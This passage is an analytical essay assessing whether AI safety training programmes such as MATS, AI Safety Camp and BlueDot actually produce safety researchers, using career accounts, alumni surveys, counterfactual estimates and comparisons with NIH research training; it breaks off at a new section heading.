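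When the marks arrive on the Friday, three people have improved. The members like each other, and one has met somebody who may offer her an internship. They will want to continue, and someone will say that the friendships were the real benefit, which may be true. They are free to start a social club for people interested in AI safety, and to recruit and ask for money on those terms. But they shouldn't use the friendships to justify continuing a group that promised something else.

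A rule like this will sometimes close a good group. With a threshold of four, one member's bad evening could decide the outcome, and some benefits take longer than ten weeks to appear. But a mistaken closure does little harm, since anyone who still believes in the idea can start again next term with a better measure, whereas a group that can always find another reason to continue may waste its members' Tuesdays for years.

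## Where today's safety researchers started

Defenders of indirect work say that many of the people who lead safety research today started in a reading group as easy to mock as that one, or in a course, a fellowship or a small project whose results are now forgotten. A strict critic would have told them to stop because the work was a waste of time.

The claim is that a substantial share of the people who now lead AI safety research entered it through courses, fellowships, workshops or exploratory projects that someone could have called safetywashing at the time. Several of these words are so loose that the claim can be made true or false by choosing how to define them.

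"Lead" should be defined before looking at names, because otherwise a defender could count every alumnus with a job and a critic could refuse to count anyone less famous than Paul Christiano. A reasonable definition of a key researcher is someone who either heads an organisation or team that mainly does safety research, or started a line of research that other people now work on. This leaves out ordinary staff researchers, grantmakers and the people who run training programmes, however useful they are.

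A dinner for eight students isn't safetywashing in the ordinary sense, because nobody presents it as reducing the risk from AI. The charge fits better when an early project was labelled as safety work and achieved very little. But MathiasKB's looser rule is to distrust anything whose first-order effects don't look promising, and that rule counts against the dinner too.

A few careers can prove that a route into safety research exists, but to find what share of leaders took it, we would need a list that also includes leaders who came some other way.

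### Careers that fit, and two that don't

Many of the first-hand accounts come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, for which Asya Bergal asked people whose work she thinks highly of how they came to do it. Bergal works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, on a team that gave over $150 million in 2025 to MATS, BlueDot Impact and many other training projects. She says she cherry-picked the accounts to some extent and chose people who had started within the last five years. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how these particular careers went, but not of how typical they are.

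Neel Nanda leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, so he qualifies under the rule. At 14 he read a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that led him to LessWrong. He went to a summer school called ESPR, and at Cambridge he made friends in the student group for effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. He still expected to go into finance, and he found AI safety weird and vague. After a call with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, he thought that he had been too much of a perfectionist and that he should find out more about the work before asking whether he wanted to do it for life.

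Neel Nanda nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three internships in AI safety. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute he did theory, which he now describes as "kind of useless impact wise". He doesn't think his experiments at DeepMind had much impact either, but he learned real skills there and saw that the work could be a career. The last internship, at the research centre CHAI, was remote, with an eight-hour time difference, and suited him badly. Anthropic then hired him to work under the mentorship of Chris Olah, and interpretability research suited him very well. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reported that by the age of 26 Nanda was running DeepMind's interpretability team, had published dozens of papers and had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. Nanda attributes his success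 mostly to luck.

Nanda's year of internships is a very good example for the defenders. The work was labelled as safety, and by his own account most of its value lay outside the research. Someone who judged it by its results in 2021 would have advised him to take the job in finance. He later found the subject he was suited to in an ordinary job under an experienced researcher, but the internships kept him in the field until then.

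Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which he founded to test models for deceptive alignment (a model behaving well because that serves some other aim). During his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines smarter than people. He then took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side, funded by a grant. He says the grant removed his excuses, because he no longer had to ask whether the work was financially responsible. He paused his PhD and joined MATS in early 2023, with Hubinger as his mentor. He had time there to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he met the first members of his team. He told Bergal that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

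His early history is harder to call safetywashing than Nanda's. A critic in 2022 would have seen a doctoral student with a small grant and a sensible plan. The critic might instead have attacked MATS, which was then little more than a year old and had few results.

Jesse Hoogland went from MATS to Timaeus, an organisation he helped to start. Its research agenda, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a network as it learns. His own estimate is more modest than Hobbhahn's. He said that something like the agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that he and his colleagues had probably brought it forward by more than a year. The director of MATS quoted this remark in the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters. Hoogland meets the rule, since other people now work on the agenda. But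 developmental interpretability is itself exploratory, and nobody yet knows how useful it is. His career therefore shows that a fellowship can produce a research leader, but doesn't show that the research will help.

The claim that safety researchers got their start in today's programmes, such as MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, doesn't hold for Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. AI Safety Camp, the oldest of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined, dates from 2018. Christiano and Olah had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the papers that set the agenda for practical safety research. They may have had help from an earlier workshop or a speculative project that went nowhere, in which case the wider claim could still cover them. In 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks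 from advanced AI, and the people who taught the next generation came largely from that group and those around it.

Less senior researchers give more striking accounts of informal beginnings. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. Harvard had no AI safety club, so he joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He went on to attend a long workshop in California and an interpretability bootcamp, intern at Redwood Research, and lead the AI safety club that Harvard students had meanwhile founded. He now works on alignment at OpenAI, and gives much of the credit to older students who kept nudging him to apply for things.

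Adam Kaufman joined the same Harvard club's reading group, found the people extremely cool and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he talked in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, now Redwood's chief executive, and he thinks he probably owes his present job at Redwood to that conversation. He reached Redwood through MATS and took time off university to stay. Neither he nor Wu meets the rule for a key researcher, but if the field's next leaders come from its present staff, they will have histories like these. The dining-hall group could not have given a funder a usable estimate in advance of how much it would reduce risk.

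### One success, several owners

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks, and each team writes up what it finds. The resulting papers include *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* and *RL in Newcomblike Environments*. This is purely exploratory work, and a sceptic could fairly ask how either paper makes anybody safer. The organisers commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research, a small research firm. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* names some of the people who came through. The evaluators thought Lucius Bushnaq, by then a research scientist at Apollo, had had the most impact among those who called the camp pivotal. They named Fabien Roger, then at Redwood, as representative of another group, whose careers plausibly turned towards safety after the camp. They also mention Rai Pokorny, a Google engineer who later joined OpenAI's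 Superalignment team, but say the camp probably played a smaller part in his case.

The AI Safety Camp organisers' list of jobs that alumni went on to includes two founders of Apollo and four of its employees. MATS also counts Apollo among its achievements. Both programmes can be right, since an organisation can have several founders and each founder may have attended more than one programme. But anyone who adds up the programmes' achievements will count Apollo at least twice. Similarly, Hobbhahn's testimony is one man's opinion about one organisation, but it appears in slightly different words in MATS's alumni survey, the programme's recruitment notices and Bergal's collection.

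Such overlaps are common. Chris Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ERA in Cambridge. He found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, 12.4% before the one he was looking at and 11.1% after it. Nine people had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

Some participants in these programmes go on to run or build other programmes. Ryan Kidd, a physics doctoral student in Queensland, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes and then joined the pilot of MATS. He sent one of its organisers a document explaining how he would improve it, and they invited him to help run it. He has co-led MATS since late 2022. Survey respondents from AI Safety Camp also listed AI Safety Fundamentals among the later projects that involved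 people they had met at the camp. This is not suspicious in itself, since the programmes need teachers. But training organisers who train other organisers does nothing about the risk from AI until someone they train does research or policy work that helps. Hobbhahn and Nanda matter to the argument because in their cases the training led to a research team.

### What people in the field say influenced them

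The closest thing to a test of the historical claim is to survey people already in the field about how they got there. Coefficient Giving ran two such surveys, in 2020 and 2023. Bergal reports that respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and training organisations, and promising early-career people. In one section, Coefficient Giving asked everyone to name the four most important influences on their career without offering a list, and the answers included "my partner".

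In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. The first four rows below are the commonest answers among the 329 people. The last three are much rarer, and many other answers came in between, but they show how seldom people named a bootcamp, a fellowship or a course:

| Influence named in the top four | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
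| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research (7 of the 9 named one of its bootcamps) | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

The table supports part of the claim fairly well. University groups top the list, and they are among the most indirect kinds of safety work. The fellowships and courses that dominate today's argument hardly appear, but this counts against them less than it might seem, because the answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022 and MATS took its first fellows in the winter of 2021–22. The table doesn't support the idea that early research projects drew people in. Respondents mostly named groups, advice, conferences and reading. They mentioned the writing of six people (Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Bostrom, Ord and the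 blogger Scott Alexander) 101 times in total, more often than university groups, though some respondents will have named two of the six. The influence of books isn't evidence for courses or fellowships, and nobody has accused *Superintelligence* of being a fake contribution.

The survey also covers a wider population than the claim does. Coefficient Giving asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and AI is only one of those risks. 80,000 Hours later described the respondents as several hundred people in the field of AI safety. Few of the 329 can have been leaders by any strict definition, and Bergal doesn't report the leaders' answers separately. She also warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was asking about, and that respondents who knew Coefficient Giving was running the survey may have thought of its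 grantees first.

### What became of the participants

The programmes' own data shows how many of their participants now work in AI safety. That is useful, but it can't show what share of the field's leaders took part in a programme. If ten of a fellowship's alumni lead research teams, they might be ten of the field's 20 leaders or ten of its 200, and the fellowship's alumni survey would look the same in both cases.

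The figures vary a good deal, partly because the people who collected them meant different things by working in AI safety.

| Data | People covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 who replied, from the first four programmes | The alumnus chose "alignment/control" or independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS alumni survey, 2025 | 106 who replied and whose cohort is known | An employer that the alumnus described as an AI safety organisation | About 95% |
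| MATS recruitment notices | Alumni who finished before 2025 | "AI safety/security", with no definition | 80% |
| AI Safety Camp, by Arb Research | 101 participants in three online camps | A first publication on AI or AI safety after the camp, apart from the camp project | 21% |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 people offered a place | Roughly full-time work that the organisers judged to be motivated by AI safety | 5% before, 36% two years later |

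The 2024 survey by MATS got answers from 46% of the alumni it covered. Of the 78%, 49 points are people working or interning on alignment or control, and 29 are people doing alignment research independently. The second group is hard to interpret. Independent research can mean a funded agenda with collaborators, or it can mean the months between a fellowship and a job that hasn't turned up yet. Some 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, and the commonest kind of publication, which 45% reported, was a post on LessWrong. Another 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. (The groups overlap, of course.)

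Only one person in 72 (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. The report had first put this at five people, or 7%. MATS then removed two who hadn't completed the programme in the period covered and two who had answered after the data closed. Including the two late answers would make it three in 74, or 4.1%. To its credit, MATS explained these changes in a published correction, but they show how much a percentage can move when it rests on a handful of people.

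More recently, someone from MATS wrote in the comments under Bergal's post that, according to its longitudinal career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey implied about 35 to one, excluding independent researchers. The two ratios come from different methods and different groups of alumni, so they don't prove that more people are leaving for capabilities work. Eight to one is what one would expect if 80% of alumni work in safety and about 10% in capabilities, so it is consistent with the programme's advertising, which doesn't mention the 10%. But 1.4% is now out of date as an estimate of the share of MATS alumni who go into capabilities work, because the programme's own staff have given a newer figure.

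The recruitment notices contain the figures most relevant to the claim about leaders. MATS says that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, and that more than 200 alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and similar places. A co-founder of a research organisation would usually meet the rule for a key researcher, but a co-founder of a firm that sells a security product might not. The listed examples include Apollo and Timaeus but also several companies that sell products, so the share of alumni who lead research is probably below 10%. Even 5% would be a lot for a programme that takes people early in their careers.

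MATS's 2025 survey had 123 self-selected respondents, and MATS calls the sample heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Among the 106 whose cohort MATS could identify, the cohort figures add up to about 101 people at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier AI companies, so at least 81 must appear under both headings. Perhaps the analysis counts a safety team at Anthropic as both, or the question covered past employers as well as present ones. The accompanying text also doesn't match the table. It says that between 50% and more than 80% of respondents in each cohort work at a safety organisation, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. We can't conclude much from the 95% figure until MATS explains the categories.

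The same survey is more informative about what people thought they had gained. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill, from 32 people, but a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21) add up to 75 mentions. Similarly, 82% of the 2024 respondents rated their fellow participants as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. This agrees with the examples of Kaufman's hot tub and Wu's dining hall. If alumni are right about what helped them, a critic who finds a fellow's first paper useless has learned rather little about the fellowship. The result is awkward for the programmes too, because a better CV helps the fellow even if it doesn't help anyone else.

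The data on AI Safety Camp and BlueDot are better in one respect, because the people who gathered them looked participants up instead of relying only on those who answered. Arb Research searched for the publications of all 101 people in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which it chose because they were all online and long enough ago for careers to have developed. It found 21 people whose first relevant publication came after the camp. It then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction. From this it estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

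A separate survey drew only 24 replies from 249 alumni. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Two of the evaluators' directors are alumni of the camp, and its organisers paid for the work and could comment on a draft. Even so, publication is the easiest of these definitions for an outsider to check. It is also the strictest, which is why it gives the lowest figure. But it can miss a good engineer on a safety team, who may publish nothing for years.

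BlueDot's figure comes from its 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals course on alignment. The organisers judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 people they accepted were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they sent out a survey and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and concluded that 123 were by then working on it more or less full time. (They give this as 37%, but it is nearer 36%.) Of the 105 new people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and 20 had shown no interest in it. The organisers believe most of those 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course.

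In 2022 the organisers didn't know who did the reading or attended each session. Some of the 342 may have taken little part, so the share among people who really took the course could be higher, but the 123 may also include people the course didn't influence. That count also depends on the organisers' judgement of people's motives from what they post online. An engineer who works on the reliability of a commercial chatbot and occasionally writes about existential risk could be counted or left out.

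Clay had the same difficulty with his 647 fellows. He estimated that about 4.5% of them, around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. When a reader asked how he had defined working in AI safety, he said he had no formal definition and had been eyeballing it. That was frank, and several better-funded organisations don't explain how they count at all. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found that it doesn't say which roles those are. LASR Labs, a London research programme, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". That would include someone who took a safety job for four months and then left for a bank. MATS's 80% would not, because it covers only people working in AI safety now. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people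 for AI policy in Europe, at least gives its numbers, 58 of 83.

Two more figures show how much definitions of AI safety work can vary. 80,000 Hours writes that over a thousand people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI by 2025. On the same page, it says that BlueDot has reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work in AI safety full time. If both figures used the same definition and the field had not grown, almost everyone in AI safety would be a BlueDot graduate. The field has surely grown since 2025, but the more likely explanation is that BlueDot's count includes many jobs that a stricter count would leave out.

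### Counting the leaders

The claim has decent support for people who entered the field in roughly the last five years. Hobbhahn and Hoogland came to lead research through a fellowship, and Nanda through a series of internships that achieved little. In the one survey that asked people already at work, a majority named some form of funded field-building. The claim has much less support for the generation of Christiano and Olah. "Substantial share" is still a guess, because every figure above describes either participants or a broad mix of staff and students.

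Someone could replace the guess with a count in a few weeks. They could start with the mentors at MATS, who number around 100 in each cohort and are nearly all established researchers, though that list would lean towards MATS's own alumni. A better list would include everyone who heads a safety team at a dozen organisations chosen in advance. The count would need the first thing each person did in AI safety, when they did it, and what came of it within two years. If 40 of 100 had begun in courses, student groups or projects with no useful result, that would support the defenders' claim that a substantial share started this way. If only eight had, Nanda and Hobbhahn would look like exceptions.

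The hard part would be deciding which of those early projects a critic could have called safetywashing. People who know that an intern later ran a team at DeepMind will find promise in almost anything he wrote. So the judges would have to read the projects with the names removed, mixed with projects by people who left the field, and say which they would have funded.

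## How much of that record the programmes caused

Even a careful count of leaders who began in fellowships would not show how many would have become leaders anyway. Fellowships choose applicants who look likely to succeed, and some of them would have succeeded without a fellowship.

Imagine two fellowships with 100 places each. The first admits students who have already decided to work on AI safety and teaches them nothing. Seventy enter the field, all of whom would have done so anyway. The second admits people who have barely heard of AI safety. Thirty enter the field, only five of whom would have done so anyway. The first fellowship can report a success rate of 70% although it had no effect, while the second can report only 30% although it added 25 people to the field.

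The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For careers, one can write it as

effect = N × (p₁ − p₀) + the value of earlier starts

where N is the number of participants, p₁ is the chance that a participant goes on to do useful safety work, and p₀ is the chance that the same person would have done so anyway. If 80 of 100 fellows enter the field and 60 would have entered regardless, the programme has added 20 people. If it also got the other 60 started six months sooner, it gained 30 years of work from them.

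How much those 30 years matter depends on how long the work stays useful. Over 20-year careers, the extra people contribute 400 years, so the 30 from earlier starts add little. If only the next three years count, the extra people contribute just 60, and the earlier starts add half as much again. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon therefore has good reason to value acceleration. MATS argued in 2023 that it probably does more good by speeding researchers up than the number hired straight away would suggest.

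Some of the people Bergal quotes describe this kind of benefit. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have ended up doing this work anyway, but that a career grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer thinks that being around people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously sped her up by perhaps six months. Giving the programmes full credit for either career would therefore overstate their effect.

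The usual argument for field-building is open to the same mistake. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal describes the naive version, in which bringing one equally talented friend into the field for life almost doubles your lifetime impact. She notes that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people. It also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. If the friend had an even chance of finding the field without you, you have added half a career on average.

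### The people who apply

MATS has looked for applicants who already care about AI safety. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety Slack workspaces and job boards, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It required background knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course, and it paid much less than a typical scholar could earn in an industry internship. MATS set these conditions partly to answer critics who feared it would supply AI companies with staff. The conditions probably reduce that risk, but they also raise p₀, because people who accept lower pay to work on a problem are likely to look for another way into the field if one programme turns them down.

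There are other signs of commitment. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. About 26% of the roughly 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 programme had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

In the same 2023 defence, MATS said that most of its scholars would have ended up working in AI or machine learning anyway. If they would have built commercial products, the programme moved people from capabilities to safety, which would be a better result than the employment figures suggest. If they would have done safety research elsewhere, the programme changed much less. MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that winter instead. About 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company that doesn't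 work on alignment. Scholars could give several answers, and the question covered only that winter, but the programme evidently included both kinds of scholar.

Kidd has sensibly proposed comparing MATS participants with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. He wrote that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient, and that some already have experience in safety research. By that comparison, much of the programme's benefit would be better research by people who would have done research anyway.

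Survivorship bias is a separate problem. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to a small workshop in California in 2022 and got an offer there to help teach a Redwood bootcamp. The teaching led to an internship and then to his present job. He calls the workshop "extremely random", and it may well have changed his life. But Bergal went looking for people whose work she now admires, so anyone who attended a similar workshop and then went into unrelated work had no chance of appearing. Nadeau also already knew safety researchers at Harvard, and someone with such contacts who misses one opportunity will probably get another.

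The same caution applies to the field as a whole. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the rise of language models but doubts that it would have grown nearly as much without field-building, citing Coefficient Giving's survey of career influences. But a student who names her university group as an influence might have named a podcast if the group hadn't existed.

### Bounds for the MATS survey

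If the 72 people who answered the 2024 survey were 46% of those it covered, there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't reply. Among the 72 who did, 56 were doing safety work. The true share is therefore between about 36% (56 out of 157), if none of the other 85 were doing safety work, and about 90% (141 out of 157), if all of them were. The reported 78% is right for all alumni only if those who didn't reply were as likely to work on safety as those who did.

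Neither extreme is plausible. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, but so do busy people who are still in it. MATS's later recruitment notices give a figure of 80%, which suggests that the reported share wasn't far off. A reader who distrusts independent research can count only the 35 or so respondents with a job or internship in alignment or control, which gives bounds of 22% and 76%.

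The table shows how many people MATS added to the safety field under different assumptions about how many of the alumni now working in it would have been there anyway.

| Alumni in safety work | 25% would have entered anyway | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (no non-respondent is) | 42 | 28 | 14 | 6 |
| 122 (non-respondents are like respondents) | 92 | 61 | 31 | 12 |
| 141 (every non-respondent is) | 106 | 71 | 35 | 14 |

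The estimate in the bottom row is two and a half times as large as in the top row, while the estimate in the first column is seven and a half times as large as in the last. MATS can find out which row is right by looking people up, and it said in 2024 that it was doing so. That wouldn't show which column is right, because LinkedIn profiles don't include the jobs people would otherwise have had.

The table also doesn't subtract anyone whom MATS put off AI safety work, as a full account would. One respondent to the 2024 survey found the experience slightly negative overall, and said it had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement.

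The head count also treats all entrants as equal, which is unfair to MATS in at least one case. Hobbhahn already had a grant for safety research before he joined, so he probably adds nothing to the count. But if he is right that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, he may account for more of the programme's effect than a dozen ordinary entrants combined.

### What alumni think would have happened

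MATS asked its alumni about their publications, and reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of respondents had published anything on alignment, so the 78% must refer to those who had, or about 38 of 49 people.

If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, the 38 answers imply between 10 and 29 publications that wouldn't otherwise exist, depending on how many people gave each answer. A programme could also have caused a publication without causing its author's career, since without the programme that person might have written a different LessWrong post the same year.

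On speed, 10% said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The first group is five to seven people, depending on whether MATS calculated the percentage from those who published or from everybody. This is fairly weak support for the idea that acceleration is the main benefit, though a programme can speed up a career without speeding up any particular paper.

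The answers are also rough. One alumnus who organised two conferences ticked three answers, saying that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months. Perhaps the two conferences had different histories. Another alumnus thought they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

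People who enjoyed a course tend to credit it with helping their careers. *Five years of the Institute on Methods and Protocols* (2025) reports a follow-up survey of alumni from a programme that trains people to run clinical trials on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. 61% of alumni responded. Over 84% of respondents were still in the field, and over 90% of respondents whose careers had advanced gave the course some credit. The course may be excellent, but any pleasant course that selects people already in the field would probably produce much the same figures. MATS similarly treats its own 2025 survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

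### Doctors who avoided the draft

The best comparison from another field comes from the Vietnam War, when the United States was drafting young doctors. A research post at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research centre, counted as service, and competition for its Associate Training Programs was fierce. *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) followed 3,075 medical graduates who had applied between 1965 and 1975. It compared those who attended with those who passed a first screening but didn't get a place, and adjusted for recorded differences between the groups.

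The doctors who attended were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and considerably less likely to later give up research for purely clinical work. Over their careers they published more, were cited more and won more grant money.

This is much better evidence than an alumni survey. Azoulay and colleagues started from a list of applicants, so they also followed the people who dropped out of research. Both groups had wanted to come and had looked good enough to pass the screening. Anything the NIH's selectors noticed about a candidate that isn't in the records could still account for part of the gap.

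If MATS had also doubled its fellows' chances, half the alumni now in safety would have got there anyway, and the middle row of the table would give about 61 extra people. Three differences suggest that MATS had a smaller effect. The NIH doctors did research full time for two or three years, while early MATS fellows had about two months, with a four-month extension for some. A doctor the NIH turned down might spend the next two years treating soldiers, whereas a rejected MATS applicant can try another fellowship. The draft also gave doctors with no great interest in research a reason to apply, so the NIH had more people whose careers it could change.

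*Broadening participation* (2026) studied a different kind of training over a longer period. It followed students in two American undergraduate science programmes for 20 years and compared them with others matched on 11 characteristics. The participants were substantially more likely to complete a PhD, even after the study adjusted for their grades and their earlier intention to become scientists. The comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences between the groups. Still, the two studies together make it hard to believe that research training only selects people who would have done the same anyway.

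MATS could run a comparison like the NIH one. For its summer 2026 programme it made about 120 offers. Each research stream ranked its applicants, made offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. MATS could pair the last person to get an offer in each stream with the first who didn't, and check after two years whether each was working in safety. With 100 such pairs, if 80% of those with offers and 60% of those without were doing safety work, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

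Even that comparison would not account for other applicants whom fellows displace. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. If an organisation can supervise only five juniors, a fellow with a better CV may get a job that another good applicant would have had. The fellow's career has changed, but the field has gained only the difference between what the two candidates would contribute.

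### From researchers to safety

Training shaped what the NIH doctors studied as well as whether they did research. Azoulay and colleagues found that the doctors had acquired a lasting habit of moving between laboratory questions and patients' illnesses. If a safety fellowship has a similar influence, the problems its mentors set matter a good deal.

A programme can also train researchers who make things worse. The standard reply is that it can still lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. A reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrated this with made-up numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS's own count is 8:1 in favour of safety, which looks far better than the even split in this example.

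A simple model shows why the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers might be the right measure. Suppose dangerous systems arrive after a fixed K researcher-years of capabilities work. C capabilities researchers will take K/C years to do that work, and in that time S safety researchers will do S × K/C researcher-years of their own. The amount of safety work done in time therefore depends on S/C. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, adding one safety researcher offsets adding up to ten capabilities researchers.

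In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical safety scholar was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because it thought most capabilities researchers did pointless things like image generation. In the later discussion, someone from MATS said the break-even point was probably closer to one for every hundred, but didn't show how they got that figure.

However, the reader's example and the 8:1 figure both leave out the counterfactual. The example assumes that without MATS the thousand people would have joined neither group. If all of them would have gone into safety anyway, the ratio without MATS would have been 10,000 to 2,000, or 5:1, and the programme made it worse. If all of them would have gone into capabilities, the ratio would have been 11:1, and the programme did more good than the example suggests.

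A more basic objection is that we can't tell from job titles what the work does. Another participant in the discussion worried about research that makes present systems behave well, and so helps companies build the next ones, but stops working once systems become much more capable than people. On this view, some of the eight should be counted with the one. The participant no longer believed the most extreme version of the argument but knew people who did.

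The model gives some idea of how bad the safety work would have to be to do net harm. Suppose there are eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, and each of the eight speeds up capabilities half as much as a full-time capabilities researcher. The nine then add as much to capabilities as five such researchers. If one safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers, half a safety researcher's worth of useful work makes up for that, or about 6% of a normal contribution from each of the eight. That sounds easy to achieve, but people who hold the extreme view think the true figure is about zero. They would add that the model ignores other uses of time, such as passing laws. An average also hides rare projects with enormous effects, and WebGPT was one if Ngo is right about it.

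Some people think safety progress can't be separated from capability progress at all. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out the view that risks such as deception appear only in frontier models, and cites a 2023 statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. A count of job titles isn't enough to judge that ratio either, since it measures neither kind of progress.

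The largest possible harm is an earlier one, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter pointed out that, loosely speaking, all three came out of efforts to get people working on existential risk, and that if the companies count as results of those efforts, the efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. The commenter wasn't sure that they should count. habryka replied that anyone who counts effects that broadly must also count the benefits, including a long public record of concern about AI that people now turn to for guidance. Bergal agreed, and thinks that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks more blindly.

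The reply is right about how to do the accounting, but that doesn't show that the total is positive. habryka himself found it plausible that the total was negative. He thinks one can predict fairly well which programmes will do harm, and his rough test is where they send people. He is wary of places where the incentives favour building more powerful systems or gaining personal power, and prefers those where people have reason to help others understand what is going on. A fellowship that places most of its alumni in AI companies would have trouble passing that test, even at 8:1.

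### The same bet in a larger field

Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that a rule of thumb advising people against working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". He is in a good position to judge the research, and he is glad that much of it exists. The evidence above doesn't justify that much confidence about what MATS itself caused, but it does count against the view that the programme should have been shut down because its first papers looked weak. MATS plausibly added dozens of researchers for a few months' training each, which was a reasonable bet provided their work does more good than harm.

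That record is weaker evidence for a new programme today. By January 2026 MATS had some 446 alumni, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, and fellowships, courses and projects get far more applicants than they can take, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. Bergal warns against assuming that what influenced people in 2020 to 2022 would work as well now. In the 2025 interviews, MATS also found that automation was increasing what newcomers have to contribute. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half of those who start in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at AI research.

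In response to doubts about time, Bergal said that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter expected the field to receive much more money soon, which would leave it short of good people to fund. Both points favour more training. But if the field lacks supervisors, another introductory course for students who already want to work on AI safety will mostly add to the number of people waiting for supervision. MATS is a much better precedent for a programme that brings in an experienced engineer who had never considered AI safety and could supervise others within a year.

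## Exploratory research and the cost of narrowing too early

Somebody usually has to work on a research direction for months before anyone knows how useful it is. Defenders of exploratory work say that critics who demand a good case for usefulness at the start will close off directions that would have turned out to be useful. A small calculation shows when that is true.

### Why the worse bet can come first

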